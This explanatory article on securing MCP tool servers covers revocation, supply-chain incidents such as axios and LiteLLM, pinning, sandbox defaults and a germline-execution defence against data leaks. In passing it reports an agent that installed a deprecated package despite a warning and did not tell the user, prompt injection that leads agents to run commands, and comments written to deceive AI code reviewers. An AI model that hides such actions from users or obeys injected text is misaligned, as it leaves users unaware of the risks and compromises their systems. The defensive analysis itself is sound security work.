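Under industry rules, a computer that can't check whether a program's certificate has been revoked should treat the program as unsigned. A computer with a "soft-fail" policy accepts the certificate anyway, so an attacker who can block the check can keep a revoked certificate working.

Timestamps also complicate revocation. Without a timestamp, a program's signature would stop verifying when the publisher's certificate expired, so the publisher sends each new signature to a timestamping service, which signs it together with the current time. According to Microsoft's *Time Stamping Authenticode Signatures*, a timestamped signature can still verify after the certificate expires or the authority revokes it, as long as the certificate was valid at the recorded time.

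The authority must therefore choose the date from which a revocation applies. Suppose the invoice server's author bought a certificate on 1 January and signed release 1.4.2 in March. A thief then stole the key on 1 May and signed 1.4.3 on 3 May, and the author noticed the theft on 10 May.

| Revocation applies from | Release 1.4.2 | Malicious release 1.4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Invalid | Invalid |
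| 1 May | Valid | Invalid |
| 10 May | Valid | Valid |

The best revocation date is the date of the theft, but the certificate authority seldom knows exactly when that was. Kim and colleagues found 62 certificates with the wrong revocation date, which left 402 signed malware files valid. They also found that authorities took an average of 171.4 days to revoke a certificate after malware signed with it had appeared. The rules gave authorities seven days, but only from when someone reported the abuse, and often nobody had noticed it.

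Those measurements are eight years old. The CA/Browser Forum (2023), where certificate authorities and software makers agree on common rules, has since tightened the duty to revoke certificates after a key is stolen or suspect code is signed. Choosing the revocation date is still awkward. At a March 2023 meeting, forum members discussed moving the date back when new evidence turns up, but noted that the underlying internet standard doesn't allow it.

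Since 1 March 2026, new code signing certificates can last at most 460 days, down from 39 months, according to SSL Insights' *Code Signing Certificate Validity Reduced to 15 Months*. This limits how long a thief can sign new malware with a stolen key, but it doesn't affect malware that already has a timestamp.

### Blocking an identity or a hash

Sigstore's certificates expire within minutes, so there is no point in revoking them. Sigstore's developers chose this design because revocation "doesn't scale well". The log entry for release 1.4.3 shows that it was signed while its certificate was valid, so the signature will still verify in ten years.

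The task of revocation therefore moves to the rules about which signatures to accept. Sigstore's *Don’t Panic* describes how a company can respond if it checks every container image at one gate before running it:

1. Remove the stolen identity from the list of accepted signers, cancel its other access, and take the bad image out of the registry.
2. Replace any malicious images that are still running.
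3. Search the public log for everything the identity signed. A signature that isn't in the log fails verification, so the search turns up every image the thief could have used.
4. Put the identity back on the list once its owner has recovered the account. Sigstore's signing keys are temporary, so the owner has no long-lived key to replace.

Blocking the signing identity would also block the invoice server's good releases, because the same workflow signed them. The company could instead block the hash of version 1.4.3. It should do this even after deleting the image, because an attacker could offer the same image again and its signature would still verify.

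All this requires a gate that the company controls. The bookkeeper has only a `cosign verify` command, which doesn't check any list of blocked hashes, and the author can't add a block to her computer.

### Replaying an old list

An attacker who controls the download server or the network can also try to hide a withdrawal. The Update Framework (TUF) limits how long that works by using signed lists of current releases that expire. To withdraw 1.4.3, the author signs a new list that omits it and offers 1.4.2. If the timestamp file expires after a day, the attacker can hide the new list for at most a day before the updater reports a problem.

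Going back from 1.4.3 to 1.4.2 doesn't trigger TUF's protection against old versions, because the updater compares the version numbers of the signed lists, not of the programs. The author's new list has a higher number than the previous one.

If signatures expire frequently, a two-day breakdown of the author's signing machine makes every updater raise an alarm, even without an attack. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these regular signatures "heartbeats" and describes them as by far the most controversial part of TUF, because they address a narrow threat. The signatures protect only users whose updater checks them, and `npx` doesn't use TUF to choose releases.

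A thief can also exploit the version check by giving a list an enormous version number, so that updaters reject the author's later lists as outdated. The Update Framework (TUF) calls this a fast-forward attack and includes a defence against it, but programmers have to implement such checks correctly. Cybersecurity Help's *Vulnerability identifier* describes a bug in the Go implementation of TUF that let an attacker force computers to install older, vulnerable software.

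### How quickly registries removed axios and LiteLLM

Two attacks in March 2026 show how long it can take to withdraw a release from a registry. One hit axios, a JavaScript package for making web requests. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces the lead maintainer's post-mortem. The attackers spent about two weeks gaining his trust by posing as a company founder and inviting him to a convincing Slack workspace. During a video meeting, he saw a message saying that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the supposed update, which was malware that gave the attackers his npm login.

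The attackers published axios 1.14.1 at 00:21 UTC on 31 March. By about 01:00, users were posting warnings on the project's GitHub page, which the attackers deleted using the maintainer's account. At 01:38, another project member alerted the community and contacted npm. npm removed the malicious versions at 03:15.

Most of the delay came after detection. An automated scanner from the security firm Socket had caught the release after about six minutes, according to Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Axios npm Supply Chain Attack*.

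The other attack hit LiteLLM, a Python library that connects programs, including some MCP servers, to AI models. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives times for this attack and for one on the telnyx package three days later.

| | axios 1.14.1 | LiteLLM | telnyx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload to first report | About 40 minutes | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 45 min |
| Upload to removal or quarantine | 2 h 54 min | 2 h 32 min | 3 h 42 min |

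A quarantined package stays on PyPI's servers, but nobody can install it. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions before the quarantine. It estimates that 40 to 50% of all LiteLLM installations at the time fetched the newest version. The number of infected computers is unknown, because build machines download the same package repeatedly.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives a much shorter exposure of about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable because PyPI handled both the upload and the quarantine. A company that searches its records for only the first 40 minutes could miss most of the installations. LiteLLM advises users to check everything installed between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, which is safer than relying on its estimate. The packages were gone from PyPI entirely by 16:00, according to LiteLLM's *Security townhall updates*.

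LiteLLM's users sent PyPI 13 reports, far more than a little-known tool server could expect.

### What removal leaves behind

Removing a release from a registry only prevents new downloads. Installed copies remain, and a server that is already running keeps running until someone shuts it down. Deleting its files may not stop it, because its code is already in memory.

Infected computers can be hard to find. The axios malware replaced its own package description with a clean one after it ran. UNU's *When trust becomes a weapon* warns that neither running `npm audit` nor inspecting the installed folder will reveal the attack. Investigators have to search build logs from the affected hours and check network logs for connections to the attackers' machine.

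Package managers can also keep installing a bad release once it has been selected. Santos-Grueiro notes that pnpm 10 applies its trust rule only when it first selects a release. If the release is already in the project's lockfile, the record of exact versions to install, pnpm installs it again without checking. Newer versions of pnpm recheck the lockfile if the user has explicitly set a waiting period for new releases.

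Stolen credentials also remain useful to the thief. The LiteLLM malware collected SSH keys, database passwords and keys to cloud accounts. According to Akamai (2026), the attackers had reportedly got into LiteLLM with credentials from its build system, and they appear to have used stolen credentials again to reach telnyx. LiteLLM traces the theft of its credentials to Trivy, a security scanner it used, which the attackers had already compromised. Quarantining LiteLLM did not stop the attackers from using credentials they had already stolen. Each victim had to cancel every exposed key, and PyPI warns that a thief can use a long-lived token long after the original attack.

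New keys should come from a clean computer. Malware that is still running on the old one would simply copy them too.

### The invoice server, from bad release to last clean machine

Suppose the bookkeeper's office has three computers that run the invoice server in a container. Hers is pinned to release 1.4.2 by its hash. Her colleague's computer fetches the newest release at every launch. The third, a salesman's laptop, updates only when he tells it to. The colleague and the salesman never set up a network allowlist. The example is invented, but the delays up to the quarantine match those in the LiteLLM case.

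| Time | Event | Machines with 1.4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The thief publishes 1.4.3 | None |
| 09:30 | The colleague starts work and the salesman updates. Both servers send invoices and the office's ocr.example key to the thief | Colleague's, laptop |
| 10:00 | The salesman leaves for a week without internet access | Colleague's, laptop |
| 10:19 | A user elsewhere reports the release | Colleague's, laptop |
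| 11:32 | The registry blocks new downloads | Colleague's, laptop |
| 14:00 | The author recovers the account, searches the signing log for other bad releases and publishes a warning with the hash of 1.4.3 | Colleague's, laptop |
| Tuesday 09:00 | The bookkeeper reads the warning. She stops her colleague's server, deletes the image and cancels the key | Laptop |
| Next Monday 09:00 | The salesman returns. Docker starts 1.4.3 from the copy on his disk without contacting the registry | Laptop |
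| 09:20 | The bookkeeper deletes the last copy | None |

Withdrawing the server took the registry two and a half hours, but it took the office a week. The thief could use the key for almost a day. Cancelling the key didn't fully protect the laptop, because the server installed there could still send new invoices to the thief in the 20 minutes after the laptop came back online.

An egress allowlist on the other two computers would have blocked the theft. A host that checked a list of withdrawn hashes before each launch would have blocked the server on the laptop when it returned, if the host fetched the list first. If the server had run without a container, the malware could have hidden elsewhere on the computer, and the bookkeeper would have had to reinstall the whole system rather than just delete the server.

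### Pinning against updating

The bookkeeper's own computer was unaffected because she had pinned the server to one exact release. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were also unaffected because its build used a fixed list of dependencies.

But pinning a version blocks fixes as well as malicious updates. If the bookkeeper had pinned release 1.3.0, which has a flawed PDF reader, a malicious PDF could still take over her server long after the author had fixed the bug.

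A waiting period eases the conflict between installing security fixes quickly and avoiding malicious releases. PyPI suggests refusing packages less than three days old, which would have kept out the malicious releases of axios, LiteLLM and telnyx. Security fixes shouldn't wait that long, so the update tools Dependabot and Renovate exempt them by default. The exemption should depend on an independent advisory, because an attacker who controls a release can describe it as an urgent fix.

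Bishop Fox recommends that companies review a server before adopting it, pin it, and review it again before changing the pin. This requires staff who can read the code. The bookkeeper could reasonably pin the image's hash, wait a few days before installing ordinary updates, and update sooner when an advisory lists her version.

### Pins that did not hold

A common recommendation is to put a version number in the host's configuration, as in `npx -y package@1.4.2`. Archestra's *Every 10th MCP server is one person* says that such a version "cannot be silently swapped underneath". That is true of the server's own package but not necessarily of the dozens of packages it depends on.

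*Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports tests by the security firm Corelight. One server on an administrator's workstation was set to a fixed release, and nobody changed its configuration. Over five weeks, it still ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, and 23 of its 69 packages changed versions, including the cryptography library and the MCP development kit.

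The cause was `uvx`, a launcher that downloads and runs Python packages much as `npx` does for JavaScript. A package usually specifies its dependencies loosely, for example as any version of a PDF library from 2.0 upward. Whenever `uvx` rebuilt the server's environment, it again chose versions from PyPI that met these requirements. Most launches reused an earlier environment, but the workstation had stored 19 builds of the same release. A rebuild during the two and a half hours when the bad LiteLLM was available could have installed it.

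The remedy is a lockfile with hashes, which fixes every package:

```
invoice-server==1.4.2  --hash=sha256:51d0...
pdf-reader==2.3.1      --hash=sha256:04be...
```

The installer rejects any file whose hash doesn't match. A list of version numbers alone is weaker. Until July 2026, someone with a stolen PyPI token could add new files to a years-old release, so the files under an exact version number could change. PyPI now rejects new files for releases older than 14 days, according to a post by its security developer Seth Larson, quoted in Willison (2026). Larson knew of no attack that had used the gap.

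A lockfile works only if the launcher reads it. The server in Corelight's test came with one, but `uvx` ignored it. Starting a container by its image digest, the hash of the image, avoids the problem because the image already contains the dependencies. If a dependency changed, the digest would change too.

Corelight then froze five servers by installing each one once from a lockfile with hashes, launching it directly and turning off update checks. Over two weeks and 457 starts, the installed packages never changed. But when the team froze one of the servers, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions `uvx` would have fetched that day, and some of these affected security. James Lagermann, who ran the tests, runs a nightly check for known flaws on the servers he maintains and updates them the next morning if necessary.

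Corelight also reviewed 35 servers from two vendor catalogues and its own lab. The recommended installation for 23 of them fetched dependencies from a public registry at each launch, installation or image build. The sample wasn't random, so the share among all servers could be quite different. But the problem is easy to reproduce, because any launcher that ignores lockfiles will cause it.

### Servers that nobody will patch

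Updating can't help when the author has stopped releasing fixes. Security researchers at Glow Labs studied coding sessions in which an AI agent had installed or suggested a deprecated MCP server, one whose maintainers tell people not to use it. Zorz reports that in 98% of these sessions, the agent appears to have taken the server's name from its training data. In the rest, the user had asked for the deprecated package by name. Glow looked only at sessions with a deprecated server, so its figures don't show how often agents install or suggest one.

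In one example, a user wanted a GitHub server. GitHub maintains its own, but the agent chose an old reference server by Anthropic from an archived repository. Glow found four serious flaws in such reference servers. The worst, in a server that controls a web browser, means that hostile text on a page can lead the agent to run any command on the computer. The maintainers replied that they had archived the server in May 2025 and would not fix it. Glow has seen no attacks that use the flaws.

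The deprecated packages have had more than 17.3 million npm downloads since July 2025. The maintainers said they would consider marking the browser server as deprecated on npm, which displays a warning but doesn't prevent installation. The warning may have little effect, since in one session an agent looked up a package, received a deprecation message, installed the package anyway and didn't tell the user.

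Company security tools also tend to miss these servers. Vulnerability databases have no entries for the flaws, and a server started through `npx` doesn't appear in a project's dependency list or in an inventory of installed applications. To remove one, an administrator has to search the host configurations on each computer.

Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, would like host applications to refuse deprecated servers, including those already installed, but says this works only if every host does it. Retraining models to forget the old names would be expensive. People who continue to use the packages would be protected only if the owners repaired them. npm could also block the packages, as it did the malicious versions of axios, but that would break the setup of anyone who still relies on them.

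## What do today's platforms enforce by default?

Software outside the server has to refuse a withdrawn server or confine an untrusted one, without waiting for the user to act. MCP leaves this to operating systems, server catalogues and host applications. By late 2026, several of them could confine a tool server, but generally only if the user installed it through their own channel. If the bookkeeper pastes an `npx` line into her host's configuration file, the server usually still starts with all her permissions.

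### The Windows rules of May 2025

On 19 May 2025, Microsoft announced a registry of tool servers for Windows 11. Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) sets five requirements for listing a server. The first is mandatory code signing "to establish provenance and enable revocation". Microsoft said that the requirements might change and that its first private preview might not enforce every protection. A public preview followed on 18 November 2025, according to Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025).

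The preview meets some of these requirements only for servers packaged as MSIX, Microsoft's format for Windows applications. The right-hand column lists the conditions under which Windows will run a server in containment, according to Microsoft's documentation as of June 2026.

| Requirement in May 2025 | Condition for containment in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Signed code | An MSIX package, which normally needs a signature before Windows will install it |
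| Tool definitions that can't change at run time | A list of the server's tools inside the package |
| Security testing of the server's interfaces | None |
| Package identity, a unique name that Windows can recognise | Same |
| Declared privileges | The server must declare which of the user's folders it wants |

The built-in list of tools addresses an attack the NSA describes. Researchers built a malicious server that showed a harmless tool description at installation, switched to a hostile one after its second use, and then got the host to hand over WhatsApp messages through a second, legitimate server. In Windows, the stored list is called a "static response", which suggests that Windows can answer the host's `tools/list` request without contacting the server. That would prevent the switch, but it wouldn't have stopped `postmark-mcp`, whose author changed the code and could have left every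 description unchanged.

### How Windows starts a packaged server

The registry's main program is `odr.exe`, short for on-device registry. Origin's *ODR* (2026) describes what the company's researchers found when they took a preview version apart in March. Suppose the invoice server's author had packaged it for Windows. It would start like this:

1. When the bookkeeper installs the package, Windows registers the server. It replaces the server's launch command with one that starts `odr.exe` as a proxy.
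2. Her host runs that command, so `odr.exe` starts under her account.
3. `odr.exe` works out which program is asking, using details such as its parent process, its certificate and its product name. It refuses a fixed list of programs, including the Command Prompt and PowerShell.
4. It checks two policies. One determines the environment in which the server may run, and the other whether the requester may use the server.
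5. Windows starts the server under a separate account, in a session of its own. `odr.exe` passes messages between the host and the server.

These checks happen before any of the server's code runs, unlike an ordinary approval prompt. The proxy also handles every message, so it can keep a log and gives an administrator one place to cut a server off. Microsoft says users and administrators can use Windows Settings or Intune, its software for managing company computers, to control which agents may access which servers.

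### What a contained server can reach

The separate account has no direct access to the user's files, settings, saved credentials or open windows, so the fake exchange servers would have had no browser profile or wallet to steal. They could still have downloaded their malware and started a second process, because Microsoft lets a contained server run programs in its own session and use the internet. The containment rules don't include a list of permitted destinations.

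A server that needs the user's files must declare which of the standard Windows folders it wants, such as Documents. Windows then asks the user for permission. But the permission goes to the host application, and every server that the host uses gets it too.

Suppose the bookkeeper keeps her invoices in Documents and runs the invoice server and a weather server from the same host. Once she approves access for the invoice server, the weather server, which never requested file access, can also read the whole folder and send it to any address on the internet. In the earlier container example, the invoice server had access to one folder, and the weather server would have had access to none. The Windows rule is also weaker than the May 2025 plan to give users control over each server's privileges.

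### Servers that Windows doesn't contain

A contained server must be a Windows executable (`.exe`). Most tool servers are written in JavaScript or Python, so their developers would have to build them into an executable and package it. A developer with an existing installer can add a small MSIX package that points to the installed program, and Windows will contain that program too.

Many authors instead distribute an MCP bundle, a single file with the server and its manifest. Windows can't contain a bundle that an author installs directly. According to Microsoft, such a bundle stays out of the registry unless the user turns on the setting "Reduce protections for agent connectors". With the setting on, the bundle runs in the user's own session. Microsoft offers the setting for testing and warns that it may expose the device to more threats. But users who want a particular server to work have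 a reason to turn it on, just as some users start a container with `--privileged` to get rid of an error.

Server developers can also avoid the registry altogether. In March 2026, Origin found that a host could still start an unregistered server with an ordinary command. The registry was available only in the Dev and Beta test channels of Windows, and only after the user had turned on experimental agent features. Of the 12 servers on Origin's test machine, 11 came with Windows and the other was Origin's own.

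The registry was still a preview in June 2026. Its documentation carried a notice that the product might change substantially before release, and Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* listed the registry's servers as experimental. So the containment is on by default only for people who have opted into the preview and whose server comes in the right kind of package.

### Microsoft's execution containers

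A second Windows component, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), did leave preview. It is an open-source library that lets the developer of a host confine code. The developer declares which files and network destinations the code may use, and MXC translates this policy into whatever controls the operating system offers. The confined code can't change the policy. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, the company's announcement of the release, gives the example of an agent that updates a website. The agent can change the site's code and read the production server's configuration, but it can't change that configuration.

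Microsoft's *Build 2026* (2026) introduced MXC as an early preview on 2 June. Its repository then carried a warning not to treat any MXC profile as a security boundary, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *At Build 2026, Microsoft Sets Up Windows as an OS* (2026). MXC became generally available on Windows 11 four months later, according to Millward's *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (2026). General availability means that Microsoft supports the product, but it doesn't show that the boundary is secure. A developer who plans to run hostile code in MXC should check whether the June warning still applies to the chosen profile.

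OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot were among the agents that supported MXC in October, while support in Claude Code was still to come. The developer chooses whether to contain the model's generated code, plug-ins, tools or the whole agent, so a host that supports MXC could still start third-party tool servers outside it.

A good default would combine automatic isolation with network restrictions, but Windows therefore provides them only separately. The registry isolates tool servers automatically but doesn't restrict their internet access. MXC can restrict network destinations, but only if the host's developer applies it to the server.

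### Docker's catalogue

Docker offers tool servers as container images, so a local server from its catalogue runs in a container with Docker's default system call filter. Since December 2025, Docker has also tied each image it builds to one commit, a recorded state of the author's source code. According to Docker (2025), its registry automatically rejects any new entry without a valid commit hash. A branch name or version tag would not be enough, because a branch's contents change and a tag can be moved to different code.

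Each night, a program looks for newer commits to the servers' code and proposes an update to the catalogue. Two AI agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, review the changes. A critical finding blocks the update, high and medium findings produce only a warning, and low ones pass. Docker's sample report rates 23 commits to a toolkit from the payment company Stripe as medium risk, so under these rules the update would get a warning.

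Docker cites `postmark-mcp` as its reason for reviewing behaviour. Ordinary scanners look for known flaws and dangerous coding errors, and the line in `postmark-mcp` that copied every email was neither. A reviewer that reads each change has a fair chance of noticing that an email recipient has been added.

A hostile author can also write code comments meant to mislead the reviewing agents, so Docker runs these agents in containers with a read-only copy of the code, no direct internet access and no access keys. This keeps a manipulated agent from stealing Docker's secrets or altering the code, but the agent could still give a malicious update a clean report. In December 2025, Docker's staff were reading the reports themselves. They planned to approve most updates automatically once they had tuned the system, which would make a deceived agent much more dangerous. As of that month, the scans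 had found several real flaws but nothing malicious.

Each server also has a label that shows whether it comes from a known publisher or from the community. Docker reviews both kinds.

Docker signs its images, and a user can check the signature with Cosign. The check uses Docker's key, so it shows that Docker published the image and recorded a particular commit for it, but not that the author released that commit willingly. Docker's examples refer to images by the tag `latest`, so the bookkeeper would still have to pin the image's hash herself.

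### ToolHive

ToolHive, Stacklok's software for running MCP servers in containers, can check a server's signature automatically before the server starts. Stacklok's *From unknown to verified* explains how ToolHive identifies the right signer. ToolHive's own registry can store each server's expected source repository, build workflow and login service. For GitHub's server, for example, ToolHive accepts only images from GitHub's repository, built by a named workflow on a GitHub-hosted machine. An impostor's copy would fail this check even if it had a genuine Sigstore signature.

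A failed comparison doesn't stop the server by default, however. ToolHive has three settings:

| Setting | If verification fails |
|---|---|
| `disabled` | ToolHive doesn't check |
| `warn` (default) | ToolHive prints a warning and starts the server |
| `enabled` | ToolHive refuses to start the server |

Stacklok recommends `enabled` for production and describes `warn`, the default, as good for migration, since many servers have no signature yet. But if nobody reads the warning, `warn` offers no more protection than having no check.

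ToolHive's network limits work similarly. Its registry has default permissions for some servers. For example, GitHub's server may connect to subdomains of github.com and githubusercontent.com on port 443. According to Stacklok's *Who are your MCP servers talking to?*, ToolHive applies these rules when the user adds `--isolate-network`, which routes the server's traffic through a filtering proxy. A built-in profile called `none` blocks everything, and Stacklok suggests starting with it and reading the log of refused requests to learn what a server needs.

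Dan Barr of Stacklok demonstrated the limit with the Fetch server, which downloads web pages. He wrote a profile that allowed only stacklok.com, then asked GitHub Copilot to fetch pages from stacklok.com and anthropic.com. The first request succeeded, but the proxy refused the second with a 403 error and logged the name `www.anthropic.com`. This shows that the rule applies to a cooperative server making a normal request. Barr didn't try a server that ignores the proxy or disguises an address. The log disappears with the proxy's container, so it has to be saved elsewhere to serve as evidence after a theft.

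The articles on both features date from June 2025, and Stacklok last revised them in January 2026.

### The official MCP Registry

The official MCP Registry is a public index that lists each server's description and location, while npm, PyPI or a container registry holds the code. Errico and colleagues noted that a publisher has to prove control of a GitHub repository or a web domain, but that nobody reviews the code.

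This check stops a stranger from listing an invoice server under a name based on ocr.example, because he doesn't control that domain. But he could register ocr-example.com, prove that he owns it and list his server under that name. The registry would have verified him correctly, and the bookkeeper could still easily mistake one name for the other.

The index leaves the remaining work to package registries, catalogues that reuse its entries, and users. This fits OX's finding that marketplaces did no vetting. The NSA mentions the registry software only as a way for an organisation to enrol servers and make them available internally. A private copy of the index would be useful for this because an administrator could decide which servers to add. But removing an entry would leave the package on npm.

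### Sandboxes for commands and for tool servers

Several agents now sandbox the commands they write, and Holmwood (2026) lists some of the methods. OpenAI's command-line Codex uses Seatbelt on macOS, and Landlock with seccomp on Linux. Anthropic's Claude Cowork runs the agent in a full Linux virtual machine on the user's computer and adds seccomp and a network allowlist.

These sandboxes protect against commands that the model generates, for instance after reading a hostile web page. A tool server is a separate program and may run outside the sandbox. Local servers in Claude Code do so unless the user sets up sandbox-runtime for them.

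If the bookkeeper asks Claude Code to list her SSH keys with a shell command, a suitably strict sandbox can block the command. But a malicious invoice server started by the same copy of Claude Code can read the keys without her approval.

One host can also treat two servers differently. Microsoft lists GitHub Copilot's agent modes in Visual Studio and VS Code among the agents that can use servers on Windows. A packaged server from the Windows registry would run in containment, while a server that the user added to the editor as an ordinary command wouldn't pass through the registry.

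On Linux, whatever the host's settings, a user can check whether a running server has a system call filter by reading the `Seccomp` line in `/proc/<number>/status`, where `<number>` is the server's process number. The value is 2 if a filter is active and 0 if there is none. To check file and network limits, a developer can write a harmless test server that tries to open a file outside its folder and contact an unlisted address, then start it the same way as the real one.

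### Advice from the NSA and the Coalition for Secure AI

The most detailed rules for tool servers are recommendations. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), which the industry group approved on 8 January, advises running a server in a sandbox whenever it opens files, runs commands or connects to a network, which covers nearly every useful server. The document also warns against treating containers as a strong security boundary and suggests adding gVisor, Kata Containers or SELinux. Docker describes its containers as strong isolation, but the flaws in runc and the Linux kernel support the Coalition's caution.

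The Coalition says organisations must verify every server's signature before installation, accept only approved servers, pin dependencies by hash and block unsigned code. ToolHive's default doesn't meet this standard because it only warns, and neither does a host that runs whatever `npx` downloads. People from Anthropic, Google, IBM and other companies contributed to the document, but this doesn't commit their companies' products to following it.

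The Coalition's list includes running servers in trusted execution environments, areas of a processor that even the machine's administrator can't read or alter. This is a poor fit for the bookkeeper, because these environments protect a server from the machine it runs on, and she needs to protect her machine from a malicious server. The Coalition notes that such environments can't fix flaws in the code they run, and that they need seccomp or similar controls as well.

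The NSA's guidance of May 2026 is more specific about isolation. It names AppContainer on Windows and seccomp, AppArmor or SELinux on Linux as ways to isolate each tool, and tells organisations to block a server's access to any files or internal networks it doesn't need. For outgoing connections, it suggests a proxy such as Squid with rules for particular web addresses and methods.

The NSA's advice on signing is to sign sensitive messages between host and server and add an expiry time so that nobody can replay an old one. This guards against tampering with the connection, but not against a malicious release. The Coalition's advice on code signatures is more relevant to third-party servers.

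Both documents recommend that organisations keep an inventory of their servers. The NSA also recommends regular network scans for unapproved servers, though a scan won't find a server that communicates only over standard input and output. It further recommends choosing actively maintained projects and putting their code through the strictest available review. A company with a security team can do much of this, but a small office's protection depends mainly on what its software does by default.

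### The defaults side by side

The table covers third-party tool servers, not the commands agents write. "Optional" means the user or the host's developer has to turn the protection on.

| Platform and date of evidence | Isolation | System call filter | Network limit | Signature check | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows registry, packaged server (preview, June 2026) | Always, in a separate account and session | Not among the containment rules | None; internet access is open | Through the MSIX package | Users and administrators can remove an agent's access |
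| Windows registry, directly installed bundle (preview, June 2026) | None; needs the setting that reduces protections | None | None | Not a condition for running | Users can turn the setting off again |
| MXC (October 2026) | Optional | Depends on the operating system | Optional | Left to the host | Left to the host |
| Docker's catalogue (December 2025) | Always, in a container | Docker's default | None from the container's default settings | Optional, with Cosign | Docker can withdraw an image, but copies remain |
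| ToolHive (January 2026) | Always, in a container | The container engine's default | Optional, with `--isolate-network` | On, but only warns | Left to the user |
| Official MCP Registry (2025–2026) | None | None | None | Only control of an account or domain | Removing an entry leaves the package and installed copies |
| Claude Code, local server (2026) | Optional, with sandbox-runtime | Optional | Optional | Left to the user | Left to the user or administrator |

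## Can a signed and sandboxed server still leak data?

Suppose the bookkeeper turns on all of her platform's optional protections. She verifies the invoice server's signature, pins its hash and runs it in a container that can read one folder and contact only ocr.example. If the author hid hostile code in the release, the server can still leak data by adding it to a request that her rules allow.

*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (November 2026) uses this kind of leak as its main example. Suppose the invoice server has a second tool that summarises PDFs without using the network. The bookkeeper puts a salary sheet that must not leave the office in the shared folder and has the server summarise it. The host keeps one server process running for the whole session, so the hidden code can hold the sheet in memory. An hour later, she asks for the total of a scanned invoice. The server sends the scan to ocr.example,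 as it should, and adds the salary sheet to the same request.

The signature is valid, ocr.example is on the allowlist, and the server makes the same system calls it makes for any other invoice. The total it returns is correct, so the bookkeeper has no reason to suspect anything.

A thief still has to collect the sheet from ocr.example. He can do that if he runs the service or if the hidden code uploads the sheet to his own account there. Even without a thief, the company the bookkeeper hired to read invoices now has her colleagues' salaries. The paper counts this as a leak no matter who controls the destination.

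A server can also mix documents within one call. Suppose the bookkeeper asks the server to annotate an invoice and gives it the salary sheet for reference. The model may use both documents, but ocr.example should receive only the invoice. Restarting the server before each call would clear its memory of earlier documents but wouldn't separate two documents that arrive together.

### What MCPGuard-Dynamic blocks

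Meta released MCPGuard-Dynamic, an open-source sandbox for MCP tool calls, on 27 May 2026. It limits which files a server can open, which programs it can start and which destinations it can contact. It enforces these limits with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel when a chosen event occurs.

According to *Agent-Warden* (2026), which describes another eBPF system for AI agents, the kernel analyses each eBPF program before loading it. It rejects the program unless it can establish, among other things, that the program's control flow is bounded and that the program accesses only valid memory. Once loaded, the program attaches to a hook, a point in the kernel's code that every event of one type passes through. MCPGuard-Dynamic loads four eBPF programs, which cover opening files, making network connections, starting programs and creating processes.

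A program at one of these hooks can check which file or address is involved, which a seccomp filter can't. It also runs in the kernel, outside the server's process, and *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that this makes it harder for a compromised agent to tamper with. But loading eBPF programs takes special privileges, whereas Landlock works from an ordinary account. MCPGuard-Dynamic also needs a security feature that the researchers had to enable at boot.

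*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* sets strict rules for a session of six tool calls. The session summarises personnel and board documents, sends an invoice to a text-recognition service and posts a press summary on a public blog. The paper runs the session three times under each of MCPGuard-Dynamic's seven configurations, one of which reproduces AgentBound, the manifest system by Bühler and colleagues.

| What the hidden code did | Three configurations without eBPF | Four configurations with eBPF |
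|---|---|---|
| Nothing (honest release) | No leak | No leak |
| Sent data straight to an unlisted host | Leaked every time | Never leaked |
| Added documents from earlier calls to the invoice request | Leaked every time | Leaked every time |
| Added other files the server was allowed to read | Leaked every time | Leaked every time |

The strictest configuration reapplies the rules for every call. This didn't help, because the server keeps the same process and memory between calls.

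The researchers don't consider this a bug and saw no need to notify Meta. MCPGuard-Dynamic controls where a process may send data but isn't meant to control which documents it sends there. Any egress allowlist has the same limit.

### How germline execution works

The paper's remedy, germline execution, keeps documents away from any process that could send them to the wrong place, rather than trying to recognise hostile code. The name comes from August Weismann's theory of heredity, in which nothing a body acquires during its life passes to the next generation.

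Someone first has to label the documents and state which labels each destination may receive. The invoice might have the label *finance* and the salary sheet the label *hr*. The basic rule for a document x and a destination d is:

```
x may go to d  only if  labels(x) ⊆ clearance(d)
```

In words, every label on the document must also be on the destination's list. If ocr.example has only *finance* on its list, it may receive the invoice but not the salary sheet. A program called the broker applies the rule. For the annotation request, it works like this:

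1. When the bookkeeper installs the server, the host checks its signature and starts it in a confined process, the germline. This process loads the code but never receives any of her documents.
2. When the call arrives, the broker sorts the possible recipients by what each may receive. Here ocr.example may have the invoice, and the model may have both documents.
3. The broker checks that the germline is still clean. It must have a single thread, no writable memory shared with other processes, and no open files or channels through which data could arrive. If it fails, the broker refuses to run the server.
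4. The germline splits off a copy of itself to serve ocr.example. This copy gets the contents of the invoice, but only the name of the salary sheet. It has no network connection, so it passes its request to the broker, which sends it to ocr.example and returns the reply. The broker then destroys the copy.
5. The germline splits off another copy to serve the model, with both documents. If this copy also tries to contact ocr.example, the broker doesn't send the request. It compares the request with the one it sent earlier and, if they match, returns the recorded reply. If they differ, it returns a placeholder and records the mismatch.
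6. The copy returns its annotation to the model, and the broker destroys it.

The earlier leak fails for a simpler reason. When the bookkeeper asks for the invoice total, the broker needs only one copy of the server, which has never held the salary sheet. Hidden code still runs in that copy, but it has no salary data to add to the request.

Some legitimate servers need to keep data between calls, such as a login token. The broker stores this data in separate compartments, so a copy that serves ocr.example can read only what ocr.example may receive. Anything a server keeps in its own memory is lost after every call.

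### Why the leak can't happen, and when it still could

The paper proves that, for any signed release, the requests a destination receives can depend on only five things:

- the call's public details, such as the tool's name and the file names
- the documents that the destination may receive
- stored information that it may receive
- a clock reading and a random seed that the broker supplies
- replies from services whose data it may receive

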